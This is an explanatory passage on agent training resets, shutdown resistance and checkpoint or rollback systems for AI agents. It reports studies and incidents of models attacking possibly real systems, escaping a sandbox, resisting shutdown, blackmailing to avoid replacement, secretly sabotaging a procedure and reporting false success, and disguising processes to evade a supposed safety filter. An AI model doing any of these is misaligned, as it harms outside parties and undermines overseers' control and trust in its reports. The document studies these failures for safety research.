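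A mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the model's behavior. Anthropic edited the record to make the surroundings look more real and let the model continue from there. When the model was about to commit to its plan, the edits raised the share of continuations that mentioned a possibly real target from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead stayed at around 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing by its original route, and even then 22% of continuations looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

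In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When an investigator asked why it was proceeding despite that chance, it lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2%. A 5% chance of attacking a stranger's system should already be enough reason to stop, so better estimates alone would not have made this model safe. It also needed to give more weight to harm it considered unlikely.

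The effect of reminders faded quickly. When Anthropic inserted a message limiting the task to the named systems, the model stopped at once in 90% of continuations. When three of the model's own turns came between the message and the next action, it stopped in 40%. This is one reason to train caution rather than rely on instructions, since an operator can't repeat a warning before every command.

These findings fit the idea that habits from resettable training carry over to the real world, but they don't isolate resets as the cause. The false statement about internet access gave the model a reason to doubt what it saw, and Anthropic accepts that how the evaluations were set up contributed to the behaviour. The other incidents don't follow the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly reasoned that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of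 the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause. It found biased reasoning of this sort in reinforcement learning records, but the rate didn't increase during training, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three models presumably learned in environments that reset, so resets alone can't explain the difference.

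A rival explanation for the incidents, that the models were trained in flawed environments where they could cheat, has experimental support. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems in pursuit of its task, behaving worse than it had before this training. Anthropic regards flawed environments as only a partial cause of the real incidents. A comparable test of resets would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, let damage persist between tasks for only one copy, and then put both in a setting they have reason to think is real.

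### Training in which some damage lasts

If resets do teach carelessness, developers can stop resetting some environments between tasks. They could give an agent a series of tasks on one machine, so that a file it deletes in the second task is still missing in the fifth. Suppose a series has ten tasks worth one point each, and the agent deletes a shared settings file at the end of the second. If half of the remaining eight tasks fail as a result, the agent loses four points, whereas it would lose none if the machine were reset after every task. The developers can still keep checkpoints, as long as they don't restore the machine before the series ends.

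Long series of tasks are slow, and an agent that ruins its machine early learns little from the rest. *Leave No Trace* set out to solve this difficulty. A more serious problem for this debate is that the harness may also be on the machine. An agent that kills the harness in the second task could lose all eight remaining points, which would train the model to guard its own process more than any single crash does. Developers could avoid this by restoring the harness at once and letting only the damage to other people's files last. The agent would then have little reason to protect itself but would still have a lasting reason to protect the user's work.

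The environments also shouldn't reveal whether they reset. If every container resets and no realistic laptop does, a model can learn to be careful only on laptops, and its caution then depends on judging correctly where it is. Mythos 5 judged this badly. If the two kinds of environment look alike, the model does better to treat damage as permanent unless it has good evidence otherwise.

The wording of the instructions matters for the same reason. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to phrase limits as instructions rather than as descriptions of the environment. If somebody leaves a connection open by mistake, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and the model may conclude that the internet it can reach is fake.

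## Whether care for the runtime becomes self-preservation

On the third view, an agent that avoids killing its own harness has learned to look after equipment without learning to value its own survival. A technician who avoids unplugging the server she is working on is careful in the same way, and her care gives no reason to expect that she will refuse to stop work at the end of the day. If this view is right, recoverable infrastructure still saves time and files, but using it in place of the agent's caution does little for safety, because that caution would not have led the agent to resist shutdown.

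The inference that this view denies has three steps:

1. Training gives low scores to runs that crash, so the model learns to crash less often.
2. The model learns this as a rule about endings, "avoid ending", rather than as a rule about the things it broke.
3. The rule spreads from accidents to deliberate shutdown and is strong enough to outweigh an operator's instruction.

The model could instead learn the rule "do not break tools". The two rules lead to the same behaviour in most programming tasks, but to different behaviour in a few situations.

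| Situation | "Do not break tools" | "Avoid ending" |
|---|---|---|
| A command would kill the agent's own harness | Avoids the command | Avoids the command |
| A command would kill the user's editor but not the harness | Avoids the command | Has no reason to avoid it |
| The operator asks the agent to end its session | Ends it | Delays or refuses |
| The operator stops the session from outside | Lets it happen | Interferes if it can |
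| The task is finished | Submits the work | Looks for more to do |

Ordinary training works against the plain rule "avoid ending". Every training run ends, and the agent usually ends a successful one itself by submitting its work. A model that avoided all endings would keep going until it hit the time limit and would score badly. Training also punishes damage that doesn't end the session. If an agent deletes Git halfway through a task, the session continues but the task may fail. Only the rule about tools covers both this case and the crash.

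A narrower rule, "do not end before the task is done", fits the training much better. It allows the agent to submit finished work and still requires it to avoid crashes. But it conflicts with an operator's wish to stop the agent halfway through. The fear of self-preservation therefore still applies, but only to interrupted tasks.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to keep running

A model could also work out that it should avoid being stopped, without any training on crashes. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that rational agents with very different goals will share some sub-goals, including self-preservation, because an agent that keeps running is more likely to achieve its goals (summarised in Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*). This is usually called instrumental convergence. An agent that reasons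 this way doesn't value existence for its own sake, and would shut itself down if that served its goals better.

Recovery changes part of this calculation. Let G be the value the agent places on finishing its task and p the chance that it will finish if it keeps running. An accident that nobody can undo costs it pG. If a restore works with probability r and costs c in lost time, the expected cost of an accident falls to about

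L = r·c + (1 − r)·pG.

Suppose G is 100, p is 0.9, and a restore works 99% of the time but uses up 1 unit of value. The agent's expected loss from an accident is then about 1.9 instead of 90. Its expected loss from a final shutdown is still 90, because the operator doesn't intend to restore the run. Recovery removes most of the agent's reason to avoid accidents, but the safety concern is its reason to avoid shutdown, which recovery leaves unchanged.

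If an operator pauses an agent and reliably resumes it later, the agent loses only c, so it gains little by resisting. The same is true if a fresh session takes over, provided the agent's goal is for the task to be finished, no matter which run finishes it. The agent again has a reason to resist when the operator abandons the task or hands it to a system with different aims.

An agent also has to weigh resistance against obedience. If q is the chance that resisting works and W is the weight the agent gives to complying, it resists a final shutdown when

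q·pG > W.

Restoring runs quickly doesn't change either side of this inequality. An off switch that the agent can't reach lowers q, so a supervisor outside the sandbox helps because it is isolated, not because it can undo damage. Developers can raise W by training the model or giving it clearer instructions.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths task

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how much it can help to clarify instructions. The company's interpretability team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in a setting adapted from Palisade Research, which had reported models sabotaging their own shutdown.

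The agent has to run the command `./next_task` repeatedly. Each call returns a maths problem, until the agent receives the message "Done" and can submit all its answers. The third call also returns a warning that the next call will shut the machine down. An agent that follows its instructions makes that call and loses its chance to submit anything.

Gemini made the call straight away in 7% of 1,000 runs. In the rest it tried, among other things, to submit early, save its results or read the shutdown script. The team counted all of these as failures to comply, even if the agent complied a moment later, so the 7% figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

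When the team then told Gemini in advance that a shutdown message might appear and that it must comply, compliance rose to 84%. Some of the remaining runs look much more like resistance, since Gemini tried to rename the script or remove the permission that lets it run. In its written reasoning, Gemini always gave the unfinished task or losing its progress as the reason. In 89% of these runs it also wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

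When the instructions said that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. The instructions also told Gemini to keep calling the command, because it had sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing. The team next added that the model itself would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, and Gemini still complied every time. Under the same instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each.

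Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance in this setting better than a survival drive, though it doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival. It regards the behaviour as an accident risk, in which a model misreads what people want. The 100% result comes from 1,000 runs with no failures, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Palisade's attempts at clearer wording had not removed the resistance completely, and when DeepMind tried that wording in its own setting, it worked less well than DeepMind's.

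In another test, the team returned to the original instructions but sent the shutdown request only after the agent had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. Gemini had often tried to save its results in the earlier runs, so a checkpoint that kept the answers and let someone resume the task might have removed much of the conflict. The team didn't test this, and a saved task is not quite the same as a finished one. But the result suggests that recovery may reduce resistance by protecting the agent's work, regardless of its effect on training.

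### Narrow and general reasons to avoid shutdown

In the comments on the post, one of the investigators distinguishes narrow from general instrumental convergence. An agent has a narrow reason to avoid shutdown when shutdown would prevent it from finishing a task it was given. A general tendency would come from reinforcement learning as a whole and would lead the model to try to preserve itself whenever it had the choice, though instructions could override this. The investigator thinks obedience and narrow reasons together explain everything Gemini did.

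Another commenter doubts that the distinction matters for safety. If each session separately infers that staying on helps with its current task, all of them will protect themselves without sharing a lasting goal. On this account, Gemini identified avoiding shutdown as useful but gave more weight to the explicit instruction. Longer tasks and more reinforcement learning could change that weighting, and developers can't write an instruction for every harmful action that is useful for a task.

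They disagree about how far people can control a model's goals in each session. The investigator would be much less worried if a sentence in the instructions could reliably put obedience first, since an unwanted drive that persisted across sessions would be harder to override. The commenter thinks the recurrence of useful-but-harmful reasoning is reason enough to worry. In terms of the inequality above, the investigator trusts developers to keep W high, and the commenter expects pG to grow.

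Someone in the comments also proposed replacing the maths task with a drive instilled by fine-tuning, and a reply agreed that this would probably produce stronger resistance. A habit of finishing tasks or avoiding crashes would be such a drive, so this suggestion matters more for trained caution. Gemini's perfect compliance with clear instructions shows that its existing training hadn't produced a drive strong enough to override them, but it can't show what a heavier penalty would do.

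### Models that judge their own replacement

A model might also favour its own survival without disobeying anyone. Migliarini and colleagues looked for this by asking models whether a company should replace one AI system with another. Their Two-role Benchmark for Self-Preservation contains 1,000 scenarios, each with scores for an existing system and a proposed replacement on three to five standard tests. The replacement scores higher on average, by up to five percentage points.

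Each model sees every scenario twice, once as the system already in use and once as its replacement. The scores are the same in both versions, so a consistent judge should give the same recommendation both times. That recommendation can be to keep the old system, since a small improvement may not be worth the trouble of switching. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the old system when it plays that system and replacing it when it plays the replacement.

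Of the 23 models, 13 had a rate above 40%. Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning had the highest, at 77.7%, GPT-5.2-Chat had 61.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5%. The inconsistency was greatest when the scores were close. Models playing the existing system often brought up switching costs that the scenario didn't mention, then dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement.

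An inconsistency like this shows that the assigned role affected the recommendation, but not why. A model that argues for whichever system the prompt calls "you" would get a rate of 100%, even if it didn't care which system was chosen. The model playing the replacement also has nothing to preserve, because nobody has installed it yet.

The researchers tried to separate resistance from ordinary advocacy by asking the same models to compare the systems without playing either. Across models, the recommendations made as the replacement consistently agreed with these neutral ones, while those made as the existing system agreed weakly or not at all in the most biased models. This suggests that most of the distortion came from defending the existing system. The result was less clear for gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. When the scores were close, its neutral judgement mostly favoured the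 existing system, so playing the replacement had skewed its answer.

A low rate of self-preservation is also hard to interpret. In a separate test with real model names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with worse scores, so it may have been deferential rather than impartial.

Extended reasoning lowered the rate from 85.6% to 41.6% in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. In the larger Qwen3-30B, describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the existing system lowered the rate from 76.6% to 67.9% without reasoning, and from 33.2% to 16.7% with it. An instruction to accept replacement lowered the rate to 32.1% without reasoning and 3.2% with it. Reasoning may help a model compare the scores, but it may also help the model notice that it is being tested, and Migliarini and colleagues can't fully separate these effects.

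None of this involves crashing a computer. Mistral-Nemo and Llama-3.1-8B, both small chat models from 2024, had rates of 76.9% and 66.2%, and they probably had little or no training in which they could break their own runtime. Penalties for crashes are therefore unlikely to be the reason these models side with the system they play.

### Blackmail and the stories in the training text

Stronger evidence of self-protection came from a 2025 Anthropic study of agentic misalignment, the company's term for a model deliberately doing harm to protect itself or its goal. Anthropic had 16 models play an email agent called Alex at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, Alex reads that an executive will shut it down and replace it that afternoon, and that the executive is having an affair. Anthropic wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the shutdown.

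Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs when they were told to serve American interests and faced a replacement with the opposite aim. GPT-4.1 did so in 80%, GPT-4o in 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none with that exact prompt. Much of the written reasoning was plainly instrumental, since the models couldn't serve American interests after being shut down.

Anthropic also varied the threat and the conflict of goals separately. Some models still misbehaved when they had no assigned goal and the replacement was a better model with the same priorities. Narrow instrumental reasons don't explain this well, because no task depended on Alex alone. When Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflict, it saw no harmful behaviour. The scenarios were fictional and left the models few honest options, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

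A year later, Anthropic offered an explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had considered whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, or whether the behaviour had spread from training on other skills. They came to think a gap in safety training was the more likely cause. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, without tools. When Claude acted as an email agent, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text about how an AI in such a story behaves. They think these expectations most likely came from science fiction.

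Gulf News quoted a blunter version in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, where Anthropic traces the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

Kutasov and colleagues support this with several experiments. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the model was playing a character its safety training hadn't affected. They also trained models on invented stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Training on a large set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

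Showing the model how to behave in similar scenarios worked less well than expected. About 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do harm lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set brought it to about 1%. Conversations in which users faced an ethical problem and Claude gave careful advice did just as well with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

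These results show that new stories can improve a model's behaviour, but they don't prove that old stories caused the problem. Proving that would require training a model from the start without fiction about hostile AIs. The case against reinforcement learning as the cause is also incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues found that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, but they tested this only in environments meant to make the model harmless, not in the programming environments where an agent might lose points for crashing.

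If the explanation is right, self-protective behaviour comes mainly from text about machines that refuse to be switched off, and dropping crash penalties leaves that source in place. Every large model is trained on such text, so a developer who wants to counter its influence still has to use training. The two explanations could also combine, because a model that has learned from this text how an AI fights for its life might act more like one if training rewards it for staying alive. This is as conjectural as the original fear that care for the runtime becomes self-preservation.

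Newer failures suggest motives other than self-preservation in the narrow sense. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated research project that was about to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini had objected that the other model would no longer be able to withdraw its consent. In one run, Gemini secretly replaced the necessary data with zeros, so that the procedure did nothing, and reported success. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Gemini's own session was in no danger, so it is very unlikely that learning to avoid crashes caused this behavior.

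The researchers had searched for scenarios that would bring out such behaviour, and in 12 of the 20 runs Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. The rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary use, but they show that a model can resist its operators for reasons unrelated to its runtime.

### Mythos 5 agents in a shared directory

Anthropic has described one incident that looks much more like a struggle to survive. It had set several Claude Mythos 5 agents to work on maths problems, and a fault in the harness sometimes started them in the same working directory. They shared files, tools and a limit on requests to the model. Many of the agents killed others using the same resources and tried to avoid being killed themselves. They gave processes misleading names, launched decoys and wrote background scripts that killed duplicates.

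Competition explains much of this. Each agent had a problem to solve, and the others were overwriting its files and using up its requests. Separate sandboxes would have ended the conflict, because the problems were independent. Without that separation, automatic restarts would have been a poor remedy. A supervisor would have returned each killed agent to the same conflict, and the agents could have kept killing one another until the supervisor reached its restart limit and called in a person.

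Agents use the same tactics to protect their work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model each had to convert the same Python program into a different language. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth. None of them knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another, locking each other's accounts and running scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version of the program report itself as TypeScript, so that a rival's monitoring script would not target it.

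In this experiment, the fight on the fourth machine threatened the agents' work more than their runtimes, so killing and disguise can occur without a wish to survive. Isolation also had limits, because separate machines protected each agent's harness but did not determine who was entitled to change the shared program.

How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. In 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to a truce, sometimes after one of them had locked the others out and then reversed the lockout. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or weren't settled within the four hours. The model that fought in the shared directory can therefore make peace when it works out that the other side has conflicting instructions. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed urge to eliminate rivals, but the agents still committed sabotage before the truces.

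One detail of the shared-directory incident fits the competition account less well. Some of the agents wrongly believed that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and killing them, so they changed their vocabulary to get past it. They may have done so only to finish their maths problems, but they were trying to evade what they thought was a control put there by people. Isolation would have prevented this without changing how the agents respond when they think an overseer is ending their runs.

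A developer could test that response separately by giving each agent its own sandbox, ending some of its processes, and stating in a log file that the operator ended them. An agent that was only fending off competitors should stop resisting once it reads the log. If it kept disguising its processes, competition would not be enough to explain the behavior.

### What a comparison of matched models would need

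None of these studies trained matched models with and without penalties for self-damage and then tested how they responded to shutdown, so we can only conjecture whether what a model learns about crashes carries over to deliberate shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues used the closest method. They gave several versions of one model the same reinforcement learning and compared their behaviour afterwards, but they varied the documents and conversations each version had learned from beforehand, not the penalties.

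Comparing two models would show whether penalties matter, but comparing three would help to show what models learn from them. One copy could lose points whenever it crashed its own harness. Another could lose points for breaking any tool, other than the harness, that it had no permission to break. The third would have no penalty for damage. The developer would also have to resume crashed runs for the second and third copies, since otherwise they would lose points for tasks that crashes left unfinished.

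The shutdown tests should include requests made halfway through the task and after it is done, with both clear and ambiguous instructions. DeepMind's results suggest that resistance will be rare when the instructions are clear, so detecting small differences will take many runs. At the usual standards of statistical confidence, telling a resistance rate of 1% from one of 2% would take roughly 2,300 per model.

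If the copies learn "avoid ending" from a crash penalty, the first copy should resist shutdown more than the other two, even after it has finished its work. If they learn "do not end before the task is done", the difference should appear only in interrupted tasks, and should shrink when the operator promises to save the work and resume it. On the third view, all three copies should respond to shutdown similarly, and the copy with no penalties should break more things.

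## How well an agent's state can be restored, and at what cost

Recovery can replace caution only if the agent can continue correctly after a restore. An agent's next action depends on its files, its conversation history and the processes running in its sandbox, so a correct restore returns all three to the same moment. Restoring only the deleted files often isn't enough.

### A server that stopped running

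Suppose an agent is repairing a website. At turn 20 it starts a test server in the background, and over the next three turns it edits the site's code. The sandbox then crashes, and a supervisor creates a new one.

If the supervisor restores only the conversation, the history describes edits that no longer exist and a server that isn't running. If it also restores the files, the edits come back, but the server still isn't running, so the agent's next test fails because it can't connect. Nothing in the history shows that the server stopped, so the agent may blame its last edit and start rewriting correct code.

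The opposite mismatch can occur if somebody rolls back the files while the server keeps running. The server may still have the newer code in memory, so a test can pass on code that is no longer on the disk. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *DeltaBox* that saving files and processes separately can also cause a mismatch, because the two copies may come from different moments. Saving between turns, when no command is running, makes it much easier to get copies that match.

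An agent's running processes don't need to be saved if the agent doesn't depend on them. According to *TenonAgent* (2026), this is safe when the conversation is stored outside the sandbox, each action runs in a new process that has ended, and all lasting changes are saved in designated folders. The system can then delete the sandbox and rebuild it from those folders. If the agent has started a server it still needs, the system keeps the sandbox running instead.

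Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) program for testing AI models, has looser rules. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, Inspect saves the messages and chosen folders every 500,000 tokens by default, and restores them into a new container. Running servers and open connections are lost, and the agent has to cope without them. By default, Inspect saves only the home folder, so restoring brings back a system tool that the agent deleted but loses a package that it installed outside that folder.

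### How often partial restores fail

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of restoring only part of an agent's state. They used 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench that an agent had already solved. In each run, they caused one failure at a random point and then tried different ways of recovering. They first replayed the model's recorded actions exactly, then repeated the tests with a live model that could react to what it found.

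Restoring only the conversation led to a solution in 6% of tasks under replay and 28% with the live model. Restoring the files as well raised these figures to 48% and 34%. The live model could sometimes rebuild what was missing when it had only the conversation, but it did worse than replay when it also had the files. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent noticed some missing state and tried to repair it, which took the run further from the one that had succeeded.

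The difference between 28% and 34% is only three tasks, so this test can't show that restoring the files helped the live model. Restarting from the beginning solved every task but increased the median time by 81% under replay and 55% with the live model.

What must be restored also depends on the type of work. In SWE-bench, agents fix reported bugs in real software projects and are graded mainly on the final change to the code. When Wu and colleagues crashed an agent on 100 of these tasks, restoring the conversation and files was enough every time, because the agent rarely started a process that it needed later.

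A checkpoint that saves files and processes can still lose the terminal session, which holds the current folder, the variables the agent has set and the programming environment it has activated. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, points out that an agent's commands often depend on this session. The group ran the same search method on Terminal-Bench with several kinds of checkpoint. A version that saved files and process memory but lost the terminal session did worse than Docker, which saved only files. That version's checkpoints were also slower, so the missing session may explain only part of the result. The group's own system, Waypoint, saves files, process memory and the terminal session, and it did best.

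### What each kind of checkpoint misses

Many coding tools save files with Git or by copying them, which is simple but covers only the files the tool tracks. Wu and colleagues note that the rewind functions of coding assistants miss installed packages, running processes and files changed by shell commands.

A copy-on-write file system can save a whole disk much faster, though it doesn't save running processes. When a program changes a block of data, the file system writes the new version elsewhere and keeps the old one, so taking a snapshot mostly means recording which blocks are current. In Wu and colleagues' tests, snapshots with ZFS, one such file system, took no more than 22 milliseconds.

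CRIU, short for Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace, is a Linux program that freezes a process and writes its memory and its list of open files to disk. It can later rebuild the process from this record, but it doesn't save the files' contents. Saving takes longer as the amount of memory grows. Saving 16 processes of 128 MB each at the same time took 1.3 seconds, and saving 64 of 1 GB each took 47 seconds, even on fast disks.

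A whole-machine snapshot saves a virtual machine's disk and memory, including the operating system's memory. It captures the test server and the terminal without anyone having to specify them. It also copies a lot of data unrelated to the task, and some systems pause the machine during the copy.

Dong and colleagues compare how long these methods take. The ranges in the table are typical values, and the single figures are averages from their tests with a coding agent.

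| Method | What it leaves out | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git working copy | Processes, untracked files | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Copy of a folder | Processes, other folders | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| Docker commit and restart | Processes, terminal session | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Copy-on-write snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | Processes | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s |
| CRIU | File contents | 0.35 s | 0.10 s |
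| Whole machine (E2B) | Anything outside the machine | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |

None of these methods can undo an effect on another system, such as a payment, and the restored agent might make that payment again.

### Saving only after something has changed

Saving everything after every turn would be the simplest way to get correct restores, but it doesn't scale well. The median turn in Wu and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs lasted 3.34 seconds, and a server with 100 sandboxes would have to make about 17 checkpoints in a typical second. When they saved everything after every turn for 96 sandboxes on one machine, tasks took up to 3.78 times as long, which was slower than restarting each crashed task from the beginning.

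Crab, the system that Wu and colleagues built, checks after each turn whether there is anything new to save:

1. A proxy between the agent and the model watches for the agent's next request to the model. That request means that the commands from the previous turn have finished.
2. A monitor in the operating system's kernel has recorded which files the sandbox has created, changed, renamed or deleted since the last checkpoint. Crab also looks for processes that have started or stopped, and for running ones that have written to their memory.
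3. Crab ignores most changes that leave nothing behind, such as a process that started and ended within the turn. It then saves the files, the processes, both or neither.
4. It does this while the model is composing its reply. If the reply arrives first, the proxy holds it back until the checkpoint is complete.

Reading the commands would be much less reliable, because about 60% of the tool calls in these runs were shell commands, and one like `python script.py` could print a line of text or start a server.

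The harness's memory changes at every turn, so if the harness runs inside the sandbox, Crab leaves that memory out of the check and doesn't save it each time. After a restore, the harness may therefore be a few turns behind the files. If it carried on from there, it might add the same line to a file twice. To prevent this, Crab answers the harness's requests with stored replies until the harness has caught up, without running the old actions again.

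In their main evaluation, Wu and colleagues replayed recorded runs of three agents on 100 tasks each and crashed each run once. Crab recovered every run correctly. On Terminal-Bench, restoring only the conversation and files was enough in 28% of one agent's tasks and 42% of another's, while restoring only the conversation was enough in 13% and 8%, respectively. Crab's runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs with no crashes or checkpoints.

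Crab is fast because most turns change nothing relevant to recovery. Wu and colleagues put the share of such turns at over 75%, with a range of 70% to 87% across the three agents. They also labelled 2,063 turns by hand to check for missed changes, and found that Crab had caught all 575 turns that changed files and all 99 that changed processes. Because only 99 turns changed processes, the true rate of missed process changes could still be as high as about 3%.

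These crashes came from outside, so the last checkpoint was always a good one. Recovery is harder when the agent causes the damage itself. If an agent deletes its own tools, Crab will detect the change and save the sandbox without the tools, so the latest checkpoint will be broken too. Crab keeps older versions, so the tools aren't lost, but somebody has to work out which version to restore.

### Restores that take milliseconds

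Dong and colleagues reduced the resources each checkpoint uses rather than the number of checkpoints. Their system, DeltaBox, relies on how little an agent's state changes between steps. In their tests, an average step changed about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files.

To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the layer the agent has been writing to and puts an empty one on top. A restore switches back to the old layers. To save the agent's process, DeltaBox uses `fork`, the Unix operation that duplicates a process. The original and the copy share memory until one of them writes to it, so making the copy takes little time. DeltaBox keeps the copy frozen and forks it again to restore the process. It also writes a CRIU checkpoint in the background, in case it has to discard the frozen copy to free memory.

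A DeltaBox checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds on average, all of it while the agent was waiting for the model. A restore took 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 from the CRIU checkpoint. E2B, a commercial sandbox, took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore on the same kind of recorded runs. Crab's median checkpoint took about 100 milliseconds and its slowest 1% took a second or more, though on different tasks and hardware. A system could combine the two approaches, using Crab's checks to decide when to save and DeltaBox's mechanism to save.

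The higher speed matters mainly for search and reinforcement learning, where a program may return to an earlier state at almost every step. In Dong and colleagues' search tests, saving and restoring took 41.5% of the time with E2B and 1–2% with DeltaBox. The difference between a two-millisecond restore and a half-second one hardly matters if an agent breaks its sandbox once in eight hours.

DeltaBox also restores less of the machine than E2B does. Its checkpoints don't cover files outside the project's folder, so if an agent deleted the system's copy of Git, a restore wouldn't bring it back. If a test server is running when a checkpoint is made, DeltaBox can't use the frozen copy and has to rely on CRIU. The program that makes the checkpoints runs in the same virtual machine as the agent, so a developer has to prevent the agent from killing it.

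### Rollback as a tool for the agent

Agents already spend time undoing their own mistakes with shell commands. Wu and colleagues examined two successful Terminal-Bench runs by Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate what a rollback tool would save. In one, the agent had to start a virtual machine and make it reachable on a particular port. It spent 17 of its 52 steps on clean-up, partly because a process it couldn't kill kept the port occupied. Replacing the clean-up with six one-second restores would have cut the run from 434 seconds to 307 (29%).

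In the other run, the agent sorted documents into the wrong folders three times and had to move them back. This took 36% of the tokens but very little time, so a rollback tool would have made the run only 3% faster. Both savings are calculated from recorded runs and assume that the agent would have called the tool at the right moments and otherwise behaved as before.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with live models in *AgentRewind*. Their program records the conversation and the files in the agent's working folder at every step, using a Git repository outside that folder. The agent gets one extra tool that lists earlier points in the run, with a summary of what happened after each, and another that returns to a point it selects. Before going back, the agent must write a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind then restores the files and the conversation to the selected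 point and adds the note. It takes the earlier replies and results from its log instead of running the commands again.

They also built a benchmark called MettleBench from five existing collections of engineering tasks. Each of its 82 tasks has 5 to 12 requirements, all of which must hold at the end. When the agent submits its work, a program describes the first failure it finds. The run ends when the agent succeeds or when the same requirement fails five times in a row.

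| Strategy | Solved by GPT-5.4 | Solved by GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a monitor blocking unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Compared with continuing forward, AgentRewind raised the task success rate by about 26 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and about 18 with the smaller model. Starting again with notes gave GPT-5.4 more than half of its gain. Returning to the middle of a run added roughly ten more points, because the agent could keep the work it had done correctly.

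In one example, an agent had to repair an astronomy library while leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged, but it ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote them. When the agent continued from there, it made new broken files that didn't match the originals. Starting again restored the originals but discarded the repairs, and none of 26 attempts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the step before the mistake, kept its repairs and used the right setting.

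The monitor, a small model that reviewed every action before it ran, nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate. A poor monitor can therefore do more harm than the errors it prevents. This monitor was separate from the agent, however, so the result is only weak evidence about a model trained to judge its own actions well.

MettleBench probably favours rewinding, because Zhuang and colleagues chose long tasks in which ordinary commands can destroy something a later requirement needs, although every task can also be solved without rewinding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which they didn't design, AgentRewind raised GPT-5.4's success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%, or by four tasks out of 89. The agent also had access to a program that detected when its work was wrong, which agents often lack in practice, and the runs had no limit on time or tokens.

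Unlike Crab's checkpoints, AgentRewind's cover only the working folder, so they would not bring back the test server in the earlier example. If the working folder is a Git repository, a rewind restores the files but not the repository's history.

The agent also has to recognise that it is in trouble and choose a suitable point. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, let the agent ask for a rollback but have a separate call to a language model decide whether to grant it. The same reviewer checks the run from time to time, in case the agent hasn't noticed a problem. Their rule for choosing the restore point r is

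r = max { i : restoring checkpoint i removes the cause of the failure }.

Restoring the most recent undamaged checkpoint preserves as much good work as possible. In practice, a language model estimates which checkpoints are undamaged from short descriptions of them, so it can still choose one that contains the damage.

### What a restored agent should remember

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes restoring an agent to a checkpoint as a choice between keeping a history that can mislead it and losing evidence that could guide it. Suppose an agent deletes a settings file, writes a poor replacement from memory and then goes back to a checkpoint from before the deletion. If it keeps its full history, it will read that the original is gone and may overwrite the restored file with the replacement. If it loses everything after the checkpoint, it will not remember the deletion and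 may repeat it.

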